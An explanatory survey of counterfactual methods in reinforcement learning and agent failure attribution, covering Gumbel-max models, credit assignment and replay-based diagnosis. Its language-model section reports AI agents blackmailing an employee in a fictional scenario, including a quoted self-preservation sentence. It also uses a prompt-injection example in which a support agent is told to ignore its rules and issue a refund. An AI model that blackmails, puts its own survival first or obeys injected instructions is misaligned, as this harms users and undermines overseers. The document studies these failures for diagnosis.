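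Adding features is less of a problem for overlap when a known policy made the choices. If the cart's network waits on green 10% of the time, recording every pixel of the image doesn't change that probability. A network that always takes its most probable action has no overlap, even if it has few inputs.

### What a learned model adds

We can also use the log to train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and then run the new policy inside the model. This requires examples of each action in each relevant state, but no logged episode has to follow the whole plan from start to finish. If there are ten equally common positions and two equally common actions, 1,000 episodes of 20 steps provide about 1,000 examples of each combination.

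We have to assume that the recorded state includes everything relevant to what happens next. The model's prediction errors can build up over many steps, and it has to extrapolate to predict the results of actions missing from the log.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how missing variables can mislead both methods. They use a simulator that tracks the heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose of sepsis patients. A policy can give antibiotics, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation. Patients die if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and go home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

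Oberst and Sontag calculated a good "physician" policy using full knowledge of the simulator, then made it take a random alternative action 5% of the time. They recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each and removed glucose and diabetes from the records. They then fitted a dynamics model to the remaining data and used it to find a new policy.

Importance weighting and the learned model both rated the new policy above the physician, but it did worse than the physician when Oberst and Sontag ran it on 1,000 new patients in the original simulator. They could not tell from either estimate what had gone wrong, so they asked what would have happened to each individual patient under the new policy.

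### One episode, many possible answers

In one round, K and J both went left at the fork. The probability that J would have gone right in that round if K had gone right is the *probability of necessity*. It measures how likely it is that J's move depended on K's.

To find what experiments can tell us, suppose J's luck is fixed before K moves. Each round is then one of four types:

- *Follow*: J does whatever K does.
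- *Oppose*: J does the opposite.
- *Always left*: J goes left whatever K does.
- *Always right*: J goes right whatever K does.

Let f, o, l and r be the shares of these types. J goes left after K goes left in rounds of the "follow" and "always left" types, so f + l = 0.8. J goes left after K goes right in rounds of the "oppose" and "always left" types, so o + l = 0.2. The four shares also add up to 1, which gives three equations for four unknowns, and l can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

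In the round we observed, J went left after K's left, so the type was "follow" or "always left". J would have gone right only if it was "follow":

probability of necessity = f / (f + l) = (0.8 − l) / 0.8

| How J uses chance | Follow | Oppose | Always left | Always right | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone noise | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Independent noise | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
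| Opposed noise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A programmer could write J in any of these ways. With monotone noise, which we assumed earlier, J draws one number between 0 and 1 and goes left if the number is below J's probability of going left. With independent noise, J draws a separate number for each of K's possible moves. With opposed noise, J draws one number. If K went left, J goes left when the number is below 0.8, and if K went right, J goes left when the number is at least 0.8.

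All three programs behave identically in every experiment, because each round shows J's response to only one of K's moves. Replaying the round with the same random draw would give the answer, but we can't do that here.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest possible bounds on quantities of this kind. Write p for the probability that J goes left when somebody forces K left, and q for the probability when somebody forces K right. If K's own choice is unrelated to J's luck, then:

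max(0, (p − q) / p) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − q) / p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the bounds are 0.75 and 1. If the noise is monotone, meaning that K going left never makes J go right when J would otherwise have gone left, the answer is the lower bound. Tian and Pearl show that this answer is still a lower bound when the noise isn't monotone.

Combining experiments with ordinary logs can also narrow the bounds. Suppose K can partly anticipate J, and J went left in every logged round even though experiments still give 0.8 and 0.2. Then no logged round can be "always right", so r = 0. The equations above give r = l, so l is also 0 and the probability of necessity is exactly 1. The bounds for combined data in *Causality in the Can* (2024) give the same result. They require the share of "follow" rounds to be at least the logged frequency of J going left minus q, which is 1 − 0.2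 = 0.8.

### The Gumbel-max model

Most environments have more than two possible next states, and it isn't obvious how to extend monotone noise to them. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, an action has four possible outcomes, and we ask what a different action would have led to:

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
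| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

We can model chance by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each outcome, and seeing where a random number falls. Suppose we observed outcome 2. The alternative action would have led to outcome 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders reproduce the probabilities in the table.

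The first answer is odd because it changes the outcome from 2 to 3, even though the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. A different outcome could have occurred only if the alternative action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the observed outcome. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

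The *Gumbel-max* model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j its own random number gⱼ, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the highest total:

outcome = the j with the largest value of ln P(j | state, action) + gⱼ

To answer a counterfactual question, we infer which values of g are consistent with the observed outcome, change the action, and select an outcome again using those values. In the four-outcome example, the outcome stays 2 with probability 0.77 and becomes 4 with probability 0.23.

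At the fork, J goes left if g for left minus g for right exceeds a threshold, which is −ln 4 if K went left and ln 4 if K went right. Any draw that exceeds the higher threshold also exceeds the lower one, so no draw makes J go right after K's left and left after K's right. The probability of necessity is therefore 0.75. We get a single number only because the model's assumptions exclude every other value.

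Oberst and Sontag applied the model to their sepsis records, drawing five counterfactual courses for each patient. On average, the counterfactual estimates were as optimistic as those from the other two methods, but they also identified particular patients to check. According to the model, in 10% of the recorded cases the patient died but would most likely have lived under the new policy.

In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five counterfactual courses ended in discharge. The model made this mistake because it had no record of glucose. In the data, stopping treatment when the other three vital signs were normal usually led to discharge, so the model predicted discharge here too. The counterfactuals helped find the fault because a doctor could compare them with the full chart, but this doesn't show that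 the Gumbel-max assumption was correct.

Other researchers adopted the model partly for convenience. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), which looks for better versions of recorded action sequences, uses it because it gives a single answer and is efficient to sample from. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the model from others that give the same transition probabilities.

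Gumbel-max can also give strange results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a case with three possible next states, where we observe state 1 and ask what would have happened from a different starting state. Gumbel-max makes state 2 more likely than usual and state 0 less likely, even though the observation seems to give no reason to change their relative chances.

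### When the recorded episode stops mattering

Over several steps, a counterfactual episode can move so far from the recorded one that the record no longer helps to predict it. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for Gumbel-max models.

In these models, every possible next state has its own random number at each step. The record is informative only about the numbers of states that could have come next in the recorded episode. If none of those states can come next in the counterfactual episode, the counterfactual transition probabilities are the same as if we had no record. We would then make the same prediction for any patient in that state, even though we wanted to know what would have happened to this one.

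Kazemi and colleagues say the recorded episode influences an alternative episode at a given step if at least one next state is possible in both. Requiring influence at every step can rule out almost any change, so they also allow alternatives that can regain influence within k steps.

In a 4 × 4 grid world, the recorded agent entered a fatal square at step 3. With k up to 6, no alternative was better, because every path still influenced by the recorded episode led back to that square. With k of 7 or more, the agent could reach the goal and earn the maximum value. In an epidemic model, the recorded policy did nothing while an infection spread from one person. Without any influence requirement, the best single change was to vaccinate that person at the start, which is sensible but doesn't depend on anything that happened in the recorded outbreak.

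The loss of influence depends on the Gumbel-max assumption. Suppose treatment A leads to states 1 or 2 with equal probability, treatment B leads to states 3 or 4 with equal probability, and states 1 and 3 are the good outcomes. If a patient did well on A, Gumbel-max gives a 50% chance that the same patient would have done well on B, because the two treatments have no next states in common. But the chance could be close to 100% if some patients are generally more resilient, or close to zero if the patients who respond to A are the ones who don't respond to B. All of these possibilities fit the same transition probabilities.

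### Separating skill from luck

Training doesn't require an accurate counterfactual estimate for every episode, as long as the errors cancel on average. The estimates can therefore use *hindsight information*, facts that the agent learns only after it has acted.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Before the game, Alice would have put the chance of winning at 50%, so an ordinary comparison of the result with that estimate gives her play credit for an unexpected win. Once she accounts for how good Megan is, the team was likely to win anyway, so her play gets almost no credit.

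Hindsight information must not be an effect of the action we are judging. At the fork, K could use J's random draw but not J's move. If the return is 1 when J goes left, J's move determines it completely. Comparing the return with its expected value given that move would therefore always give K zero credit, and K would learn nothing.

J's random draw is safe to use because K can't affect it. With monotone noise, there are three cases:

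- If the draw is below 0.2, J goes left either way, so K gets no credit.
- If it is between 0.2 and 0.8, J follows K. The expected return under K's policy is 0.9, so K gets 0.1 for going left or −0.9 for going right.
- If it is 0.8 or above, J goes right either way, so K again gets no credit.

The average credit for going left is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is the ordinary advantage. But the credit's variance falls from 0.16 to 0.0024, so K needs far fewer rounds to learn from it.

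An agent usually can't observe such a draw directly. The 2020 method learns to extract useful information from later events without a model of the environment, using a training penalty to keep that information independent of the action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) introduced an earlier family of methods that also use later events to assign credit, but these can fail when skill and luck lead to the same final observation.

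*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) demonstrates that failure with a task in which the agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while a coin toss determines it on the luck branch.

One method replaces some recorded actions with actions from a baseline policy and measures how much the return changes. It repeats this for different sets of actions and uses Shapley values to divide the total change among the individual actions. The method reuses the recorded outcome when the altered episode has the same state and action as the recorded one, and draws a new outcome otherwise.

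In a version with only two decisions, the baseline policy chooses at random and the coin toss comes straight after the first decision. When the skill branch ends in success, the last action gets 0.375 and the first gets 0.125. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the return of 1 and the baseline's average. On the luck branch, the last action gets zero, and the first gets 0.25 after a good toss and −0.25 after a bad one, which average to zero.

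Li and colleagues tested the method on a 100-step version of the task. It outperformed all the others when substantial noise was added to the rewards, but several existing methods did as well or better without the noise. In a second task, the agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row to earn the full reward, but at any step it could take a shortcut that ended the episode with about half that reward. Only the version of their method that also replayed the most informative parts of past episodes still performed well when the task was longer than 10 steps. It used fewer real episodes than the other methods but no less simulation overall, because it ran 16 counterfactual episodes for each real one. It also requires a simulator or model that can continue from the altered states.

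The credit each step gets depends on the baseline policy. In a grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, a random baseline gives nearly equal credit to most of the 13 steps. A baseline that follows the shortest route but ignores walls gives almost no credit to the steps after the door.

It also depends on an assumption about noise. Li and colleagues assume that outcomes in different states, or after different actions, are independent. For J's response at the fork, this gives a probability of necessity of 0.8, compared with 0.75 for Gumbel-max. They note that any environment can be represented this way without changing the best policy. That justifies the assumption for training, but it doesn't show that the credit for a particular episode is correct.

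### Editing the past instead of imagining the future

An ordinary world model predicts what will happen after an action. A *counterfactual world model* also receives a record of what happened and predicts how it would have differed after another action. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look Back* that the second task can be easier, much as editing a picture can be easier than painting a new one.

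In one of their tests, several agents each try to match a number, and all receive the same reward, which is minus the sum of their squared errors. If the total is −30 and one agent was off by 2, that agent contributed −4 and the others −26, so a perfect choice by that agent would have given a total of −26. The agent can work out the others' contribution from the reward, so it doesn't need to predict what they will do. This works because the others don't respond to its choice. At the fork, J does respond to K, so K would need a model of J as well.

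Kim and colleagues compare the return of each action with counterfactual returns for the same episode. They prove that the policy updates are correct on average if the counterfactuals are exact for any noise model that fits the environment. At the fork, for example, K's average credit for going left is 0.64 × 0.1 − 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.06 with independent noise and 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 with opposed noise, the same as with monotone noise. Only the variance differs. It is 0.0032 with independent noise, 0.0064 with opposed noise and 0.0024 with monotone noise.

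A counterfactual world model is easiest to train on pairs of episodes that share the same random events, but producing such pairs usually requires a simulator. Without them, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates images from random noise. They work out what noise would have produced the recorded image, then generate a new image from the same noise with a different action.

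They tested this on a browser game in which a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds. The counterfactual model kept the recorded obstacles in place much better than an ordinary world model, with an average pixel error of 2.34 compared with 9.57. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model. The ordinary model's result varied widely across the 15 training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a few very poor runs may account for much of the difference.

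### When to report an interval

For an average effect, a single estimate with a confidence interval is appropriate if the log has good overlap and hidden confounding is unlikely. For one episode, we also need to know how randomness affects the outcome. If J is a program and we can read how it uses its random draws, we may be able to calculate a single answer. Otherwise, we should usually report the bounds, and add a point estimate only if we state the noise assumption behind it.

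Sometimes the bounds are enough to answer the question. At the fork, they run from 0.75 to 1, so K's move was probably necessary under any assumption about noise. If J went left half the time after K went right, they would run from 0.375 to 0.625, and we couldn't say whether K's move was probably necessary. If J never went left after K went right, both bounds would be 1.

Over many steps, there are two sources of uncertainty: limited data and the unknown noise. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate intervals that include both. In a grid world, they used episodes from a poor policy to estimate the return of the best one, which was really 333. The table gives average bounds over 100 recorded episodes:

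| Episodes used to learn the model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| None needed (true probabilities known) | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data narrows the interval, but most of the width remains even when we know the transition probabilities exactly. These bounds already assume counterfactual stability and a related condition, that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual. Without such assumptions, the bounds for individual transitions are often too wide to be useful. The intervals may also be somewhat wider than necessary, because they can combine probabilities that no single noise model would produce together.

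Intervals also help in deciding which actions to change. Lally and colleagues look for the fewest changes that would have achieved a given expected return even in the worst case. In one recorded grid-world episode that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most counterfactual paths, but none reached the goal. Changing two actions allowed over 60% to reach it.

Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were needed. In the Frozen Lake environment, policies chosen with the interval method had an average worst-case return of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for those chosen with Gumbel-max. This difference shows how much the apparent benefits of Gumbel-max policies can depend on an assumption that the data can't test. It doesn't show that these policies would do worse under the true noise, because the comparison favours the interval method, which is designed to maximise the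 worst case.

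## Finding the step that caused a language-model agent's outcome

A language-model agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system. At each step, the model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far (the context), chooses an action and receives the tool's result, which becomes part of the next context. When a run goes wrong, a developer can read the whole transcript and still not know which step to fix.

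*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but that step only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

Shah treats the run as a structural causal model and allows five changes at any step:

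- *Resample*: let the same model choose its action again.
- *Force an action*: replace the agent's action with a chosen one.
- *Replace a tool result*: for example, return a different order from the database.
- *Edit the history*: change what the context says about earlier steps.
- *Swap the model*: let a different model take over from that step.

The agent then continues to the end, making all its later choices afresh. Those choices are partly random, so the same change can lead to success in one run and failure in the next, and we must repeat the continuation and compare how often each outcome occurs. It takes about 100 runs to estimate a proportion near one half to within 10 percentage points.

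If a developer edits one step of a failed run and the rerun succeeds, that single success is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded without the edit. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, took 62 failed runs of agents doing simulated office work, returned to a random step in each, and repeated the agent's own action there. The agents went on to succeed 27.7% of the time without any correction.

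### Why an irrelevant early step can seem to matter

Suppose the support agent agrees to the refund 30% of the time it faces this decision, however it looked up the order, and always issues a refund it has agreed to. In the recorded run, it agreed. We resample one step at a time, keeping the earlier steps as recorded:

| Step we resample | Later choices that change too | Chance of a wrongful refund | Apparent effect |
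|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | The decision and the payment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decide to refund | The payment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Issue the refund | None that matter | 1 | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, because resampling the lookup also redraws the decision.

Shah addresses this with the *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule selects the decision, the last step at which choosing again could still have prevented the failure. The rule also found the right step in an artificial three-step model where Shah had made the middle step decisive.

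The step the rule selects can depend on how many continuations we run. Suppose the agent rereads its work before finishing and has a 10% chance of catching the mistake. With ten continuations, the interval for the effect of this final check would probably include zero, so the rule would select the decision. With several hundred, the interval would exclude zero and the rule would select the check, even though its effect is much smaller than the decision's. It therefore helps to report the effect of every step as well as the step the rule selects.

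We can also avoid the problem by resampling the later steps on both sides of the comparison. The chance of a wrongful refund is 0.3 both before and after the lookup, so the lookup contributed nothing. The decision raised the chance from 0.3 to 1, so it contributed 0.7. Each contribution is again an advantage, with failure as the outcome.

0.7 is also the probability that this particular run would not have failed if the agent had not taken the recorded action. This is called the probability of necessity. When failure is certain after the recorded action, Tian and Pearl's upper and lower bounds on it are equal, and here both are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

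### When two steps have to go wrong together

Suppose an agent pays the wrong amount only if it misreads the refund policy and then skips a check that would have caught the error. Each mistake has a probability of 0.3 when we resample that step, independently of the other. The agent made both mistakes in the recorded run.

If we resample one step and keep the other mistake in place, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3. Each step has an effect of 0.7 by this measure, and the two effects sum to 1.4. But resampling both steps lowers the chance of failure to 0.09, so their combined effect is actually 0.91. If we instead measure each step while resampling the other, each has an effect of 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the sum, 0.42, is too small.

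The Shapley value averages each step's contribution over the two orders, which gives each step (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455, for a total of 0.91. In a simulation with the same probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, Shah estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, with a total of 0.909.

The point-of-commitment rule selects only the skipped check. This is correct if we want to know the last chance to save the run, but it leaves out the misreading, which was also necessary for the failure. The rule can also select the earlier of two decisive steps. If either mistake were enough to cause failure and both occurred, resampling the second step would change nothing. Resampling the first would redraw both and save the run 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The rule would therefore select the first step, even though correcting that mistake would not have saved the run if the second had still happened.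 Each step would have a Shapley value of 0.245.

To calculate Shapley values, we have to keep a later action as recorded after changing an earlier one, and the combination may make no sense. For example, if the agent looks up a different order, the recorded refund still goes to the original order. Shah's tests used small artificial models with known answers, so they show that the calculations work but not how well they describe failures of real agents.

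### Sentences in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and we can treat each sentence as a step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and these 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

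At each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that redrew it. From the second set, they used only those where the new sentence had a different meaning, according to a similarity score from another model. The *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

importance = D( P(answer | sentence replaced by a different one) ‖ P(answer | sentence kept) )

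Both sets of continuations redraw everything after the sentence being scored, so an irrelevant early sentence scores close to zero. Continuations that keep one sentence also redraw the next, so they can be reused to score it, but an average solution still takes about 14,400 continuations. The estimate is least reliable for sentences the model nearly always writes. If 95 of the 100 redrawn sentences mean the same as the original, only five continuations are left to compare.

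Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the highest importance. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gave the highest scores to calculations. The two methods can disagree on a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. A calculation that reaches 19 would greatly change an immediate answer. But if an earlier decision to check the total had made that calculation almost inevitable, redrawing the calculation would change little, and the decision to check would get the higher counterfactual importance.

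Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's later computation from using a given sentence, which measures the sentence's direct effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only weakly (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is expected, because resampling measures the total effect.

Removing a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same thing again two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the content did not reappear, and counted the attempts. They measured the sentence's importance using only continuations with nothing similar in them. They applied this method to 20 blackmail runs from each of four models, in a fictional scenario where an AI agent can blackmail an employee.

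Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, changing a probability from 50% to 54% gives a divergence of about 0.003 nats. Removing planning sentences had a larger effect, but removing every sentence that plans blackmail is close to removing the decision itself.

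The result shows that the written statements had little effect, but the model could have the same motive without writing it down. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, one piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers, much as activation patching copies activations between runs. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive step.

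The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. When a handwritten edit has no effect, the reason may be that it didn't fit the model's reasoning.

Resampling can also identify steps that a solution doesn't need. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced each step, continued the reasoning several times, and deleted the step if the result usually stayed valid. On one set of school mathematics problems, this cut the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The procedure uses the correct answers, so the number of removable steps is more informative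 than the gain in accuracy.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

A method that needs much less compute is to give another language model the transcript and ask which step was decisive. Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and co-workers (2025), tests this on expert-annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. It also describes a later method, based on causal inference from logs, that named the right step 36.2% of the time.

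Experts can disagree about which step was decisive, so newer benchmarks create failures with a known cause. In 2026, *Who&When Pro* introduced 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure. If the agent sometimes fails by chance, this filter must continue each run several times to exclude harmless errors. *AgenTracer* used replay and error insertion to train a small model that outperformed large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

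*VERSE* (2026) tested its model on 1,354 runs with one inserted fault. The model named the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. On 208 failed runs that people had annotated, its first choice was a flagged step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. These figures don't establish steady progress from the earlier 14.2%, because the tasks and labels differ.

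High agreement with labels can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Counts of labels have a similar problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that 84.9% of the unsafe actions in one dataset followed malicious text in responses from online services. Such responses also made up 84.6% of the labelled test cases, so the count doesn't show that they are especially dangerous.

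Canale and Soulis instead score a diagnosis by what happens when they apply it. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. They restore the run to that step, apply the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

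The placebo has to start from the same step because the chance of recovery varies along the run. It was 3.5% at the first irreversible action and 27.7% at random steps. Part of this gap arises because Canale and Soulis selected runs that rarely recovered from that first irreversible action.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), but no differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Always choosing the last step reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45.2 to 28.1 points, even though the model could still choose the replacement action. If Canale and Soulis had ranked models by how often each chose the step most others chose, that ranking would have correlated only 0.43 with the ranking by repair.

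Diagnosis may also be easier when the model's input shows that the run failed. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the same runs as they unfolded, without their outcomes, and could intervene once, its effect fell to 30.6 points. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two tasks.

### Repairs that work without identifying the cause

Resampling can't find a mistake that the agent always makes. If the support agent agreed to every such refund, resampling its decision would show an effect of zero, just as a move that a policy always makes has an advantage of zero. Forcing a better action would reveal the mistake, so forced replacement suits the failures in *ReplayRCA*, which the agents repeated on most fresh attempts.

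However, a forced action can also help in ways that have little to do with the original mistake. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy at step 3, and we make it read the policy again at step 10. The run may now succeed even though step 10 didn't cause the failure.

In one run from *ReplayRCA*, the checker reported only a missing or incomplete email to the customer. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models proposed looking up an order at step 34, which raised success from zero in five to three in five. Both replacements count as repairs, although they are nine steps apart. Five continuations also give only a rough estimate for a single run. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna for a second set of diagnoses, its scores on individual runs changed by 21 points on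 average.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient test. A model proposes three corrections to a step, and the step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of them turns failure into success. The test has no placebo, so if each rerun had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, an irrelevant step would pass 62% of the time.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. On three of their four benchmarks, which account for 354 of those repairs, they predicted the outcome of the repaired run instead of executing it. On the fourth, a set of programming tasks, *CausalFlow* repaired 41.2% of failures. A method that rewrites the answer without looking for a responsible step repaired 80.3%, although with larger edits. A high repair rate is therefore weak evidence that a method finds causes, although it is useful to someone who wants working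 code.

One control is to give the same help at other steps. If rereading the policy works equally well at steps 5, 8 and 10, the agent needed the information, but the success at any one step is only weak evidence that the step caused the failure. We can also test the suspected error directly by inserting it into successful runs and measuring how often they fail.

### Restoring the run

All these comparisons assume that a run can be restored to the same point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Under this standard, the researcher should either freeze a working state in the middle of the run, change only the relevant part of the history, and let the same agent continue, or use an estimation method validated against such experiments. The report should also include a *replay certificate*, which measures how closely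 the restored run matches the original when nothing has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that no such certificate was reported for any of the earlier methods they examined, including *Causal Agent Replay* and *CausalFlow*.

Their test shows why the measurement is needed. They restored 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a scripted policy instead of a language model. Every restored state matched the saved data exactly, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed all the differences.

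Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the scripted policy retried until it succeeded. The experiment doesn't show how much such mismatches change the outcomes of real agents.

With a commercial model, even a perfect snapshot may not allow an exact replay. Shah explains that a provider's output can vary even at the lowest randomness setting, because rounding depends on which other requests the computer is processing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four responses they could compare matched, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled. We can still average over many continuations if the model's behaviour has the same distribution each time. But without exact replay, we can't recover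 what one particular run would have done with the same random draws.

Tools with side effects are harder. We can't unsend an email, and a real refund stays in the customer's account. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason, and Canale and Soulis built a simulated office. Replaying stored tool results works only while the agent makes the same requests. If it looks up a different order, there is no stored result to return. Liu and Li (2026) add in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that external services may have changed since the original run.

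Editing only the transcript avoids some of these problems, but it measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. If we delete the refund from the transcript but leave it in the database, the agent may discover the contradiction when it next checks the account. Such edits work better when only the text matters. For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers moved a false claim from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user or tool, without changing its wording. The model became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly.

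### Exact credit in a team of language models

Teams of language models that communicate only through text are easier to restore. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, show that a saved transcript is enough if it contains everything that affects what follows. They distinguish three cases:

- *Recorded*: the transcript includes every relevant message, tool result and memory, and we can restore them all.
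- *Resampled*: some component is random, but we can draw it again from the same distribution. The estimate stays correct on average and becomes noisier.
- *Hidden state*: something else affects the continuation, such as a database that has changed. The method then offers no guarantee.

To measure the credit for a message, Chen and colleagues sample several alternatives from the same agent, let the team finish the task several times after each, and subtract the average result of the other alternatives. They call the credit exact because it needs no learned critic and its only error is sampling noise. That noise can still be large. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance is:

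variance of the credit = σ² n / (c(n − 1))

Here σ² is the variance of the result after a given message. With four alternatives, four continuations of each and a 50% success rate, the standard deviation of the credit is 0.29, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. The formula doesn't include the number of agents, but with a fixed budget, a longer chain leaves fewer continuations for each message.

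Chen and colleagues tested these estimates on a team where one agent plans and the other solves the problem, comparing them with a more precise reference that used 16 continuations per message. Estimates from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, which fits Moghaddasi's finding that critics can predict returns well and still misjudge credit. A team trained with the executed credit scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods.

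Other methods measure an agent's contribution by removing it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates how the result would change without one agent's contribution while the other agents stay fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that this measures the value of having the agent at all, and that replacing its message with an empty one can put later agents in a situation they would rarely encounter. The resulting error is the same for every alternative message at a given point in the run, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But the error differs between points, so comparing one agent's credit with another's is unreliable.

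At the start of each round of training updates, Chen and colleagues freeze a copy of the team's policy and use it for all the continuations. The credit therefore applies to that copy, and they have to measure it again after the update.

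## Measuring influence while policies keep learning

If agents keep training after we measure their influence, their responses to one another change, and a correct estimate can become wrong. Sometimes we want to measure those changes, for example to predict how other agents will behave once they have adapted to a new policy.

### Frozen, adapting and retrained effects

Suppose an apple is at the end of one of the two paths at the fork, on the left 90% of the time. K can see the apple and always goes to it. J can't see it but gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, so J has learned to prefer whichever side K chose. J still takes the other path one time in five because it is exploring. As before, J goes left with probability 0.8 if K went left and 0.2 if K went right, so it reaches the apple 80% of the time.

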